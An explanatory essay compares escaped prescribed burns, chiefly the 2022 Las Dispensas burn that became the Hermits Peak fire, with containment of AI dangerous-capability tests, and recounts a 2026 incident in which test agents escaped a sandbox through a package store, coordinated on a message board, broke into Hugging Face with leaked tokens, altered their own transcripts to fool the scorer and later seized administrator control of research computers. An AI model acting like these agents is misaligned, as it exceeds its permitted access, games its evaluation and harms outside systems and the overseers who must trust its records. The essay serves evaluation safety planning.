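# What escaped prescribed burns teach about containment planning for dangerous capability tests

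## Planned burns and dangerous capability tests

A prescribed burn is a fire that a land agency lights under a written plan to reduce fuel or restore a landscape. A dangerous capability test checks whether an AI system can do something harmful, such as break into computers, often with some of its usual safeguards reduced. In both cases, people deliberately create a hazard in the hope of avoiding a larger one, and the hazard occasionally crosses the boundary set in the plan. Fire agencies call this an escape. The word also suits cases where an AI agent (a model that uses tools to act over many steps with little human direction) acts on systems outside its test. Several agents did this in 2026, including agents in an OpenAI test that reached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July.

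American fire agencies share a planning standard and have about twenty years of reviews of burns that went wrong. AI evaluators have had much less time to develop either, which is why the fire record is worth examining.

### Why agencies burn on purpose

Many American forests carry more fuel than they once did. In *Fully Following Leading Practices for Agency Reforms Would Strengthen Prescribed Fire Program* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, attributes this to a century of fire suppression, logging and grazing. Dead wood and undergrowth pile up, and crowded small trees let a ground fire climb into the canopy and become a crown fire, which spreads fast and is hard to contain. A planned fire in mild weather consumes the grass, needles and twigs that would feed a wildfire in worse weather. It does little to large trees, so crews often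 thin a stand with saws or machines first and then burn what remains, either across the whole area (a broadcast burn) or in heaps (a pile burn). The benefit is temporary. According to GAO, a treatment remains useful for about five years in the fast-growing pine forests of the Southeast and for ten or more in the dry conifer forests of the West.

So a land manager chooses between a fire now and possibly a worse one later. The National Wildfire Coordinating Group (NWCG), an assembly of federal, state and tribal bodies, included that choice in the minimum standard for federal burns. NWCG (2022) tells planners to compare a burn with its alternatives, including doing nothing, and not to assume that doing nothing carries the least risk. Planners therefore have to estimate the risk of leaving the forest alone, but the standard does not imply that burning is safer.

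How much benefit prescribed burns provide for the risk they carry is debatable. Lighting fires on purpose, and letting other mild ones burn, can significantly lower the chance of a later extreme fire in the same place, according to a study covered in the Washington Post's *Why setting forest fires on purpose prevents extreme blazes* (2026). But a burn only provides this protection if a wildfire reaches the area while the effect lasts. *Encountering Prescribed Fire* reports that, of the Forest Service land in the contiguous United States treated with prescribed fire between 2003 and 2022, 6.2 per cent had encountered a later wildfire by 2023. That figure understates the eventual benefit, because land treated in 2022 had barely a year to encounter a wildfire, and burns also serve other purposes, such as wildlife habitat. Even so, the agency risks an escape with every burn, and only a small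 part of the land it treated over those two decades had needed the protection by 2023.

American policy has recently moved away from planned burns. The Forest Service's controlled burning fell by almost half in 2025, according to OPB's *Trump administration falls behind on wildfire prevention with risky fire season ahead* (2026). *Trump administration seeks to stomp out all fires quickly* (Bellisle and Brown, 2026) reported that the government had created a new federal fire agency and revived a previously discredited policy of putting out every wildfire fast.

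### The people on a burn

The agency administrator is the line officer with authority over the land, in the Forest Service usually a forest supervisor or district ranger. This person approves the burn plan, authorises ignition for a set period, and must provide for a timely wildfire declaration if the burn escapes. The burn boss runs the fire on the ground. NWCG recognises three grades of burn boss, matched to the complexity of the burn, and only the top grade may run a high-complexity burn.

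Under the burn boss, a firing crew lights the fire and a holding crew keeps it inside its line. The crews have to coordinate, because fire lit too fast, especially from the air, can overwhelm the holding crew. On a small, simple burn, the burn boss may also take on the holding job.

Under the standard, the administrator and the burn boss must both sign before ignition. The administrator decides whether the agency accepts the risk of the burn, and the burn boss decides whether that day's weather, fuel and crew match what the administrator accepted.

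### One burn from plan to declared out

Planning for a burn often begins years ahead. The need for it is set out in the forest's long-term plan, and its likely effects are covered in an environmental analysis. A burn boss then drafts a plan for the site, with 21 elements in a fixed order. The central element is the prescription, which is the measured range of weather, fuel and fire behaviour within which the crew may light the fire. Other elements rate the burn's complexity as low, moderate or high, describe how the crew will light the fire and keep it within its boundaries, and list the extra people and equipment to call on if it escapes them. Another element specifies who may declare the burn a wildfire, and under what conditions.

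A second burn boss then does the technical review. NWCG bars the plan's author from this role and requires the reviewer to hold, or have held, a qualification at least equal to the difficulty of the burn. The reviewer checks, among other things, that the ignition, holding and contingency plans fit the predicted fire behaviour, both inside the unit and in the fuels next to it. The administrator then signs the plan.

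Ignition also needs a separate authorisation with an expiry date, which NWCG intends the administrator to sign at a later sitting than the plan, because a forest can change between the day the plan is written and the day of the burn. The U.S. Forest Service's *National Prescribed Fire Program Review* (2022) lists such changes among the causes of past escapes. After the review, the agency shortened each authorisation from a window of time to a single 24-hour operational period, so a burn lasting several days needs a new one every day.

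On the day of the burn, the burn boss gets a weather forecast, confirms that the crew and equipment in the plan are present, and briefs everyone. The burn boss also completes a go/no-go checklist, and ignition can begin only if the answer to every question is yes. Each day of lighting requires a new checklist.

The crew then lights a test fire, a small first ignition in a place that resembles the rest of the unit and is easy to control. KUNC's *This year saw more prescribed fires than ever before* (2023) describes one, on a burn meant to cover about seven square miles of forest. The crew zigzagged down from the top of a hill, dripping burning fuel, and the flames were about a foot high. They would continue for the day only if the fire consumed the forest fuel well without burning too hot.

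For the main ignition, that crew split into groups, each with its own zone to light and, later, its own stretch of edge to watch. A fire truck known as Big Red and a bulldozer for cutting firebreaks stood ready. The district ranger, who was the agency administrator, was visiting farming communities in a nearby valley at the time.

Holding starts at the first ignition and continues long after the last. As the fire dies down, holding becomes mop-up (putting out the remaining heat) and patrol (checking for more). NWCG requires the plan to state the minimum crew for every phase until someone declares the fire out. The burn boss stays responsible until then, unless they formally hand the fire to another burn boss or to the local fire organisation.

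### How often burns escape

According to GAO, the Forest Service carried out almost 50,000 prescribed burn projects from 2012 through 2021, and 43 of them, or roughly one in 1,160, ended in a wildfire declaration.

The Forest Service's own 2022 review says that 99.84 per cent of its roughly 4,500 burns a year go according to plan, which leaves about seven that do not. GAO also gives "about seven" near the front of its report, but the list in the same report works out at 4.3 a year. Wildfire Today quoted Randy Moore, then chief of the Forest Service, as saying "about six". The percentages may cover different years, or "according to plan" may be a stricter test than avoiding a wildfire declaration. All of these figures are on the order of one burn in a thousand.

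GAO counts a burn as an escape only if an official declares it one under conditions set in the burn plan, regardless of the area burned. The 2021 list includes the Four Mile burn in Idaho, which burned a quarter of an acre outside its boundary. Burns that cross their lines are not listed if the crew stops them without a declaration.

A different way of counting gives a much higher escape rate. *Temporal and spatial pattern analysis of escaped prescribed fires in California* (Li, Baijnath-Rodino and colleagues, 2025) defines an escape as fire outside the planned area that the people and equipment on site cannot manage without outside help. It uses 310 escape records and 4,679 prescribed fire records from 1991 to 2020. Dividing the first number by the second gives an escape rate of 6.6 per cent, more than seventy times GAO's.

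Li and colleagues rightly warn against doing that division, because their burn records and escape records cover different sets of fires. The burn records come mainly from government agencies and miss many small private burns that went well, while a large escape on private land does appear in the wildfire databases. The escape records also include agricultural burns. GAO's rate is more trustworthy because both its numbers come from one agency's projects over the same ten years, though it covers only that agency.

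The escape rate per burn is also a poor measure of harm. Of the 43 escapes GAO listed, the median burned 68 acres beyond the boundary, 24 stayed on Forest Service land, and six damaged houses or other structures. The largest covered roughly 20,000 acres. A few months after GAO's period ended, two escaped burns in New Mexico merged into the Hermits Peak fire, which burned more land than all 43 combined. Only two of the 43 came from burns rated high complexity, while 29 came from burns rated moderate and 12 from burns rated low. The hardest burns may get the best care, or there may simply be few of them. GAO's list doesn't give the total number of burns at each level, so it can't show which explanation is right.

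### What a dangerous capability test involves

Hacking ability, like most of a model's abilities, emerges in training rather than being built in piece by piece, and people find out about it by testing. In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) treat such tests as an early warning of risk that can give laboratories and governments time to change policy.

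The developers run many of these tests themselves, and outside bodies run others, including the nonprofit METR, Apollo Research, the security firm Irregular and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). A common test of hacking ability is "capture the flag", in which an agent must break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden item. An agent that succeeds certainly has at least that much ability, which *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls a lower bound. A failure is less conclusive, because the agent might have succeeded with a better prompt, a better tool or another attempt.

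Safeguards interfere with that measurement. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and they add classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous inputs and outputs. When a model refuses to write an attack program, evaluators can't tell from the refusal whether it could have written one. So they turn some of the safeguards off. OpenAI (2026) says it lowered safeguards in some tests of its models to measure underlying capability, which differs from how the released product behaves.

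A model's underlying capability matters because its safeguards can fail. Users find ways around refusals, and someone who steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) can remove the safeguards. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues for testing models both without safeguards and with them. The first test estimates how dangerous the model could be, and the second estimates how much of that danger the safeguards prevent. According to the paper, companies and outside evaluators often run one of these tests but rarely both.

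Because the agent's safeguards are lowered, evaluators put it in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep it away from outside systems. They also use a monitor, which may be software or people, to watch the agent's actions or reasoning for signs of trouble. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) recommends two layers of containment. Evaluators may relax selected safeguards within the inner sandbox, but they keep the outer boundary at full strength. Lu also recommends that the monitor collect its records through a one-way channel, so that its findings don't reach the agent and change the behaviour under study.

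Lu points out that an agent, unlike a conventional program, may respond to failing a test by planning again, trying another tool or looking elsewhere for information, because its evaluators gave it a goal and left the method open. If the intended route is blocked, the public internet becomes useful to the agent, so the test itself gives it a reason to try to get out of the sandbox.

Two tests in the summer of 2026 had weak containment. In one, by OpenAI's account, Irregular told the agents that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it to them. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain, and a model broke into the real website. In the other, UK AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, so that agents could fetch tools as a human attacker would, and had disabled the classifiers. It later identified 19 events in which models from two laboratories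 went beyond the scope of the test. OpenAI's account does not give the number of runs, so readers cannot calculate a rate to compare with GAO's one in a thousand.

### The case for testing and the parallel behind it

Evaluators argue that a dangerous ability is in the model whether or not anyone looks for it. If they don't test for it, customers, criminals or the developer's own staff doing other work may be the first to discover it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that waiting until just before release may be too late. An AI model can do damage while it is still inside the laboratory, so checks before sale suit it less well than they suit cars and toys, where the main risk falls on the buyer. OpenAI argues for outside testers in particular, saying they help it validate and understand risks before deployment.

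NWCG's warning about taking no action rests on similar reasoning. Capability builds up in models that nobody has examined, much as fuel builds up in an unburned forest. In both cases, people accept a small hazard at a time and place of their choosing so that they don't face a bigger one unprepared.

The parallel is imperfect, though, because a burn makes the forest less dangerous by removing fuel, while a capability test leaves the model's abilities unchanged and produces only information. That information reduces risk if somebody acts on it by adding safeguards, tightening security or delaying a release. In that respect, a capability test is more like the test fire than the burn. The crew on the hillside in KUNC's report also lit a small fire mainly to learn something, which made sense because they were prepared to stop if they disliked what they saw.

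No published work appears to compare prescribed burns with dangerous capability tests. Lu's article covers containment, monitoring and shutdown for AI tests in some detail but doesn't mention fire. The comparison is therefore an analogy that still needs testing. Evaluators can try a rule that works on burns, but only AI tests can show whether it would contain an agent.

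## The Las Dispensas burn of April 2022

The Hermits Peak fire began as a planned burn called Las Dispensas. The burn boss had picked a small unit where fire seemed less likely to escape than in the alternatives. The fullest account is the U.S. Forest Service's *Gallinas-Las Dispensas Prescribed Fire Declared Wildfire Review* (2022), which the agency's chief, Randy Moore, ordered about five weeks after the escape. The U.S. Forest Service (2022) also released the burn boss's narrative and log of the day, which explain more of the reasoning behind the decisions.

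### Protecting a city's water

About 17,000 people in and around Las Vegas, New Mexico, depend on Gallinas Creek for their drinking water. In May 2000 a wildfire burned a small part of the creek's watershed, and ash and sediment reached the city's treatment works about 22 miles downstream. A bigger fire could do far more damage, and the forest, with 700 to 1,000 trees per acre, was dense enough to fuel one. In 2001 the Forest Service began planning to thin and burn the land above the city to make such a fire less likely.

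The planners knew that a prescribed burn might escape. The environmental assessment listed this as one of three key issues, and the version the agency approved in 2006 lowered the risk by having crews thin 1,600 more acres before burning than originally proposed.

The district had trouble with an earlier burn in the watershed. In the autumn of 2017, crews lit piles of cut wood, expecting snow that mostly didn't come, and the fire crept away from the piles. It stayed inside the project area, but in January 2018 the district declared part of it a wildfire because ash might reach the city's water. A follow-up analysis identified communication and "prescribed fire preparation and risk" as common themes.

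### The backlog

Three interruptions then stalled the work. A government shutdown sent most Forest Service employees home in December 2018. From September 2019 to October 2020, a court injunction to protect the Mexican spotted owl restricted thinning and burning across the region. The pandemic sent most employees home again in March 2020. Meanwhile, national targets were rising. In November 2021, Congress provided $3 billion to restore ecosystems and reduce wildfire risk, and some regions faced the prospect of quadrupling their fuel reduction work.

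Las Dispensas was the district's priority burn for the year and covered 1,204 acres. The U.S. Forest Service's *Gallinas Prescribed Fire Declared Wildfire Review* (2018) lists the district's normal output as 400 to 600 acres a year, so this project amounted to two or three years' work.

The 2022 review team concluded that the delays had created urgency to "catch up", and that expectations from the forest, the district and the burn boss had become unrealistic. District fire employees felt pressure to "accomplish the mission", which the team said may have led them to take greater risks.

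That "may" is appropriate, because the district had also shown that it could wait. It called off burning in autumn 2021 because of dry, windy weather, and again in March 2022 because snow and wet roads made the site unsuitable. On Monday 4 April, it postponed the burn until Wednesday because of wind. But each delay used up part of a short season, and by Wednesday the district had a crew on hand, good conditions for dispersing smoke and a forecast that seemed to fit the plan.

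### Choosing Unit 10

On 24 March the burn boss and the district ranger, who was the agency administrator, signed an authorisation to ignite from 1 to 30 April. Snow fell on the weekend before the burn, and the authorisation described it as offsetting the long drought. The burn boss asked a regional meteorologist about the wind and learned there was a solid window for burning.

The plan split Las Dispensas into ten units. According to the burn boss's narrative, the staff narrowed the choice to four that they believed had burned before and had fairly light fuel on the ground. They chose Unit 10, about 150 acres, because the forecast northwest wind suited it and because a burned strip there would protect the neighbouring private land during larger burns in the autumn. They decided to burn only that unit. Part of Unit 10, just north of where the crew would start, had no recorded fires and held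 a lot of dead wood.

A state inmate crew of 14 dropped out shortly before the burn, leaving 31 people, including a hotshot crew (a highly trained team of about twenty wildland firefighters). The plan required only 18, which the review team later judged too low.

When staff telephoned residents and local officials about the burn, most responded positively, but a few raised concerns about the drought, the wind and whether anyone would watch the fire around the clock. The day before the burn, a firing boss (the person who directs the lighting) discussed with four of the hotshots whether the cut wood near the line was too dense. The U.S. Forest Service reviewers also found that some of the crew thought, both before ignition and after the test fire, that the dry conditions would make the burn harder and riskier. These crew members still accepted the assignment.

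### The morning of 6 April

The day started cold. The burn boss briefed the crew at a campground at 09:30 and completed the go/no-go checklist. The crew then split into two groups, Alpha on the southern side of the unit and Bravo on the northern and eastern sides. Each had its own firing and holding crews. The road was too narrow for one of the two fire engines, which stayed at the campground, so the nearest water was in a small off-road vehicle with a tank and a pump.

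At 11:34 the crew lit the test fire on top of a rocky knob, where the fuel was lighter than in much of the unit. The fire burned well, though flames climbed into the crown of one tree. The burn boss called the test a success, and dispatch (the office that relays messages and sends out crews) logged the decision at 12:34. Bravo kept lighting along the ridge so the fire would back slowly downhill, and Alpha started at 13:00.

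The first spot fire, lit by embers that had crossed the line, appeared on Bravo's side at 13:35. The crew put it out immediately. At 13:51 the burn boss phoned a senior fire officer to ask for extra crews for the following day. Nobody answered, so the burn boss asked the district's fire management officer to follow up.

### The afternoon

The second spot fire was more serious. A trainee directing Bravo's lighting had asked for one more pass down the slope. The person who made the pass came back up unannounced, lighting a second strip on the way. The two strips burned together in heavy dead wood, groups of trees torched, and at about 14:26 the crew found a 10-by-20-foot spot fire outside the line. Bravo stopped lighting. Alpha sent its holding crew and two igniters to help, and together they stopped the spot fire at a quarter of an acre.

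Meanwhile, Bravo's firing boss radioed Bravo's holding boss several times and got no reply. Some people on the burn were using the hotshots' internal frequency, and others couldn't reach them on the shared one.

At 14:39 the burn boss told dispatch that things were going well on Alpha's side, that Bravo had caught a few small spot fires, and that the engines should be able to hold the quarter-acre one. At 14:55 the burn boss reported that the crews had got around it. Dispatch then confirmed that a second hotshot crew would arrive in the morning.

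The burn boss had some reason for confidence, since the crew had caught every spot fire so far. But catching the last one had taken people away from Alpha, and soon afterwards the tank vehicle almost ran out of water. The crew now had less to spare for the next spot fire than an hour earlier.

The burn boss already wanted to stop for the day. According to the narrative, the plan was to bring fire around the northeast corner, join it to Alpha's side and then stop lighting, which would leave a burned strip along the edge overnight. So the crew's last ignition was meant to finish the day's work safely. Stopping halfway would also have been risky, because it would have left unburned fuel between the fire and the line.

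Bravo's firing boss first held off because the wind kept shifting. After several more failed calls, a hotshot squad leader reached the holding boss on the crew's own channel. The holding boss reported that everything was good, with no new spots. At about 15:45 the trainee radioed that lighting would continue, and three people carried fire down the slope. The firing boss asked the trainee to hold them, but they had already reached the bottom.

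By 15:55 there were several spot fires, and the crew stopped all lighting. At 16:06 the burn boss reported about a dozen spot fires to dispatch and asked for contingency crews, which were at a training event in Taos. Taos was nearly two hours away, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Findings in fire report 'incredibly disturbing'* (2022).

At 16:15 Bravo's firing boss reported that there weren't enough people to catch the spot fires. Over the next five minutes the crews withdrew to their vehicles while the spot fires merged. At 16:30 the fire ran uphill through the treetops to the ridge. The burn boss and the fire management officer agreed that it was now a wildfire. At 16:38 dispatch passed their recommendation to the district ranger, who declared it a wildfire less than an hour after the crew had resumed lighting.

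The burn boss took command of the wildfire and wanted the hotshots to keep working along its slower flanks. According to the burn boss, their superintendent agreed that the crew had followed all procedures but wasn't comfortable sending people back in, and took the tired crew to Las Vegas to eat and rest for the night. Local engine crews stayed. Aircraft were dropping retardant by 19:00, and the other hotshot crew arrived that evening instead of the next morning.

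### The toll

By 19 April, almost two weeks after the fire started, crews had it 91 per cent contained, according to the U.S. Forest Service's *Wildland Fire Management Fiscal Year 2022 Annual Report and Large Fire Review*. That day a second fire, Calf Canyon, broke out from piles the agency had burned in January. Strong winds on 22 April drove both fires northeast, and they merged the next day. Crews did not fully contain the combined fire until 21 August. It burned 341,735 acres, or about 534 square miles, and was the largest wildfire in New Mexico's history.

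GAO reports losses of at least 160 homes and more than 900 other structures, based on a federal notice from August 2023. The Albuquerque Journal had reported at least 400 homes in June 2022, while the fire was still burning. GAO's figure is probably more reliable because it came later, although the two counts may not cover the same things. In 2022, the Office of the Governor of New Mexico said the fire had displaced tens of thousands of people (*Governor Lujan Grisham statement on cause of Calf Canyon Fire*).

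The Forest Service's annual report lists no deaths from the fire itself, but later floods from the burned area killed at least three people, according to the online article *Wildfire Wednesdays #141*. Badly burned soil stops absorbing rain, so the water runs off, carrying ash and debris. In 2022 the floods also contaminated the Las Vegas water supply, which the burn was meant to protect.

### The dispute over whether the crew followed the plan

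The U.S. Forest Service's review, published on 21 June 2022, chiefly found that the people on the burn followed their approved plan and believed they were within its limits, but that the forest was much drier than they recognised. Recent snow and cool weather had hidden the effects of a long drought. The review also found that the burn boss and the fireline supervisors were fully qualified, and that the burn boss did not hesitate to recommend a wildfire declaration. In the foreword, Moore went further and wrote that the employees "followed all procedures and policies".

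Other findings in the same document are hard to reconcile with Moore's sentence. Humidity fell below the plan's minimum, the crew missed a trigger that called for more frequent weather readings, and the test fire was in a spot that wasn't representative of the unit, though the plan required one that was. No one had ticked off the topics covered on the briefing checklist, and not everyone had signed it. The reviewers also wrote that personnel kept lighting after "clear indications of high fire intensity and receptive fuels".

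It is easier to defend the narrower finding that the crew followed the plan in having the required approvals, forecasts and qualifications, and more people than it called for. They didn't keep the fire within the plan's limits. This is consistent with the review team's wording, since the team wrote only that the crew believed they had done so.

New Mexico's governor, Michelle Lujan Grisham, criticized the Forest Service the day it published its review. In *Governor condemns missteps identified by Forest Service review of prescribed burn* (Office of the Governor of New Mexico, 2022), she asked how officials could repeatedly approve an old plan without adjusting it for the drought, and how a crew could carry it out "without any immediate data for weather conditions". She also called the agency negligent and complained that nobody appeared to have been held to account.

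The first objection is strong. The plan dated from December 2019, when its technical reviewer asked for no changes. The district ranger signed it again in October 2021, after a dry year and after contractors had left heavy concentrations of cut wood near the lines. The complaint about weather data is overstated. The crew had a forecast made for the site that morning and took hourly readings by hand, but some of those readings were wrong, and the crew had no working automatic weather station that represented the area.

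Representative Teresa Leger Fernández, whose district includes the burned area, told the Albuquerque Journal that the agency had shown a "cavalier attitude" to the chance of an escape. Henderson and Nilsen's CNN article, *US Forest Service admits errors in routine prescribed burn*, presented the review as an admission of mistakes, although Moore had presented it as an account of staff who followed the rules.

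The text supports both descriptions, because the review team recorded whether each listed element of the plan was consistent with policy and whether it had contributed to the escape. The team judged every element consistent with policy, but it also found that six of them, including the prescription, the holding plan and the contingency plan, had contributed to the escape.

AI evaluators could make the same mistake with a dangerous capability test. If a laboratory checks only that a test plan is complete, properly signed and in line with policy, it could approve a plan whose assumptions about the agent or the sandbox are wrong. The Las Dispensas plan had passed that kind of check more than once.

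## The OpenAI test that reached Hugging Face in July 2026

OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox it used for cybersecurity evaluations. In July 2026, agents in one of those evaluations escaped the sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. The fullest account is OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, gives an outside account based mainly on the agents' messages and recorded reasoning. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their agreement with OpenAI covered only 26 June to 13 July, so OpenAI is the main source for what came before and after.

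### The test and its sandbox

The test used ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known vulnerability and must turn that weakness into a working attack. As in other capture-the-flag tests, the agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden flag.

Agents running on two models took part in the attack. One was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and that it never meant to release. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95 per cent of the agents ran on this model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

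OpenAI switched off its classifiers for the test. The agents also ran without the standing instructions in OpenAI's released products or the automatic reviewer that checks risky actions before a model takes them. After the incident, OpenAI found that its ordinary ChatGPT set-up and instructions could make agents over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. It's unclear whether that set-up and those instructions would also have lowered the scores that the test was meant to measure.

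Each agent worked in its own container, a computing space that was supposed to have no internet access and no contact with other agents. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog that OpenAI hosted on its own computers. Artifactory could fetch packages from the internet, and many agents shared the same login to it. The isolation therefore depended on a service that connected the agents to one another and to the internet.

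Some of the tasks may have been impossible. No OpenAI model had produced a correct answer to 198 of them, and ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended vulnerability. OpenAI also gave some agents far larger computing budgets than its customers get, and many ran for days. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions made it clear that only the intended vulnerability would count. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI has not published the prompt, so outsiders can't check the wording.

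### Warning signs from May to early July

Agents began misusing Artifactory during training, well before the July test. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave one an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on online files the agent couldn't open. The agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, failed, and left a file behind. Four days later, another agent, which was missing a protein database file, left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and added their own, using Artifactory as a message board.

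By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet through Artifactory. On the same day, agents in unrelated research created pages on Hugging Face using login tokens that its users had accidentally exposed. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion, but its agents were already using other people's Hugging Face accounts more than six weeks before it.

Training may have encouraged this behaviour. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that agents had probed their surroundings without authorisation more often as training went on, and had sometimes earned rewards for it.

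On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym tasks gained administrator control of Artifactory. The next day, a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but advised that the test did not have to stop.

Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory and made it unavailable. Responders investigating the outage found an unauthorised administrator account. They took the service offline, rebuilt it, removed the shared login from new work and blocked the route the agents had used. The rebuild happened to erase the message board. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

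OpenAI's shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), adds that an internal team had seen both the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. Staff had therefore noticed the problem twice, in May and on 27 June, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know the board existed or why it mattered. The responders repaired the flaws they knew about, but the agents still shared a service that was connected to the internet.

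### Six days in July

The repair failed after just under two days. The rebuilt Artifactory came online early on 6 July, and shortly after midnight on 8 July an agent used it to reach an outside website.

That evening, an agent stuck on an impossible task started a new message board by posting a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Wijk and colleagues. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never joined the board. Those that joined were usually stuck, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed came from the 198 that no model had solved.

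The agents soon divided up the work. One sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others recruited agents for experiments that might make them fail their own tasks but would teach the rest of the group something about the test. The recruits were near the end of their budgets. A single agent could not have run some of these experiments, because it would have stopped running before it saw the result.

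On 9 July, agents broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base outside OpenAI. The next day an agent found valid Hugging Face login tokens in a public dataset, 14 by OpenAI's count, and shared them with the other agents. Early on Saturday 11 July, the same agent exploited a weakness in how Hugging Face processes datasets and obtained confidential data from one of its servers. Hundreds of agents then dropped other work to join in. That afternoon an agent ran its first command on a Hugging Face server. By OpenAI's account, the agents went from controlling a small part of one server to administering several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

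About 700 agents joined the attack. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this seldom stopped them. One paused because it thought it should not harm real systems without authorisation. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. A few agents refused, and one called the activity "clearly unethical".

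At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once. By early that morning, all eleven agents that the investigators' analysis ranked as the most important coordinators had stopped. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but they don't know what it was. The attack then slowed, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, before anyone at OpenAI knew that the company's agents were responsible.

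### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

At first, both companies thought the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that its models had gone to extreme lengths to find solutions. Hugging Face inferred the same from records of the agents' actions, according to its timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face that would reveal how the benchmark's scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could already produce the answer to any task. But they had read the published paper on the benchmark and believed the scorer would also check how they had found each flag.

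The agents were wrong about how the test was scored. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had worked out. The attack on Hugging Face did not improve the agents' scores.

To check the motive, Wijk and colleagues had an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other runs. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 per cent of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. These figures are rough because the investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully, and because other copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack.

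Their explanation is still more convincing than the original, because it accounts for why the agents kept going after they had the flags. It also rests on the agents' recorded reasoning, whereas Hugging Face had to infer the motive from what the agents did. OpenAI's position is less clear, because its technical report still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, while its shorter account says that many agents carried on because they were thinking about the scorer.

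If agents are looking only for the answers, evaluators planning a test can reduce the incentive to go online by keeping solutions off the internet. That would not be enough if the agents are also trying to learn how they are being graded.

The agents also tampered with the records of their own actions to try to fool the automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they examined. All the alterations were small trials, and none of the reasoning they read was about fooling people. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both accounts can be right only if those logs differ from the transcripts OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues.

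### What the agents reached

According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face and took full control of at least one underlying machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, internal network and staff messaging system. An agent changed the contents of one private repository, but the change never reached Hugging Face's released software.

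The damage to customers was narrower. According to Hugging Face's technical report, quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the only customer assets the agents accessed were solutions to hacking challenges, stored in five datasets. The timeline Schneier quotes also lists some operational records of search queries. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no sign of tampering with public models or datasets.

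The timeline Schneier quotes also lists some operational records of search queries. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no sign of tampering with public models or datasets.

The two companies initially differed on which database the models had reached. OpenAI's statement of 21 July said that the models had taken solutions from Hugging Face's production database. SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach* reports that Hugging Face later established that network restrictions had kept the agents out of its main production database, and that the five datasets were in a separate internal one. Hugging Face's account is probably more reliable, since it came later and concerns the company's own systems.

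By 28 July, OpenAI had found that during the incident the agents had also used credentials exposed on the internet to enter four accounts on four outside services. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two. Modal said that its platform was not compromised. Axios reported that a Modal customer had left an entry point open to anyone on the internet.

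### Detection and the event of 19 July

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with an AI system that sorts through security alerts. When its staff tried to use commercial AI models to analyse the attack, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to a model they could run on their own computers. They also closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the incident to law enforcement. When Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, it didn't know whose agents were behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer, asking whether its data was affected.

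Meanwhile, agents had turned back to OpenAI's research computers. On 13 July, they stole a key from Artifactory that let them forge administrator credentials, and left copies of their materials in its storage. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found those materials in a separate test and used them to regain administrator access without repeating the original break-in. The materials had stayed dangerous after the earlier activity died down, like the January burn piles that became the Calf Canyon fire.

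The agents then gained administrator control of a research cluster, a group of computers managed together. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and took over parts of the test environment. They also changed network settings, which may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. OpenAI says these actions played no part in the Hugging Face breach and did not affect customer data. The outside investigators did not examine the events of that day.

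A security alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, before most of this had happened. The agents read the secrets at 14:43 and broke out onto the underlying machine at 15:59. At 17:34, an agent finally solved one of the hacking challenges in the intended way. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert.

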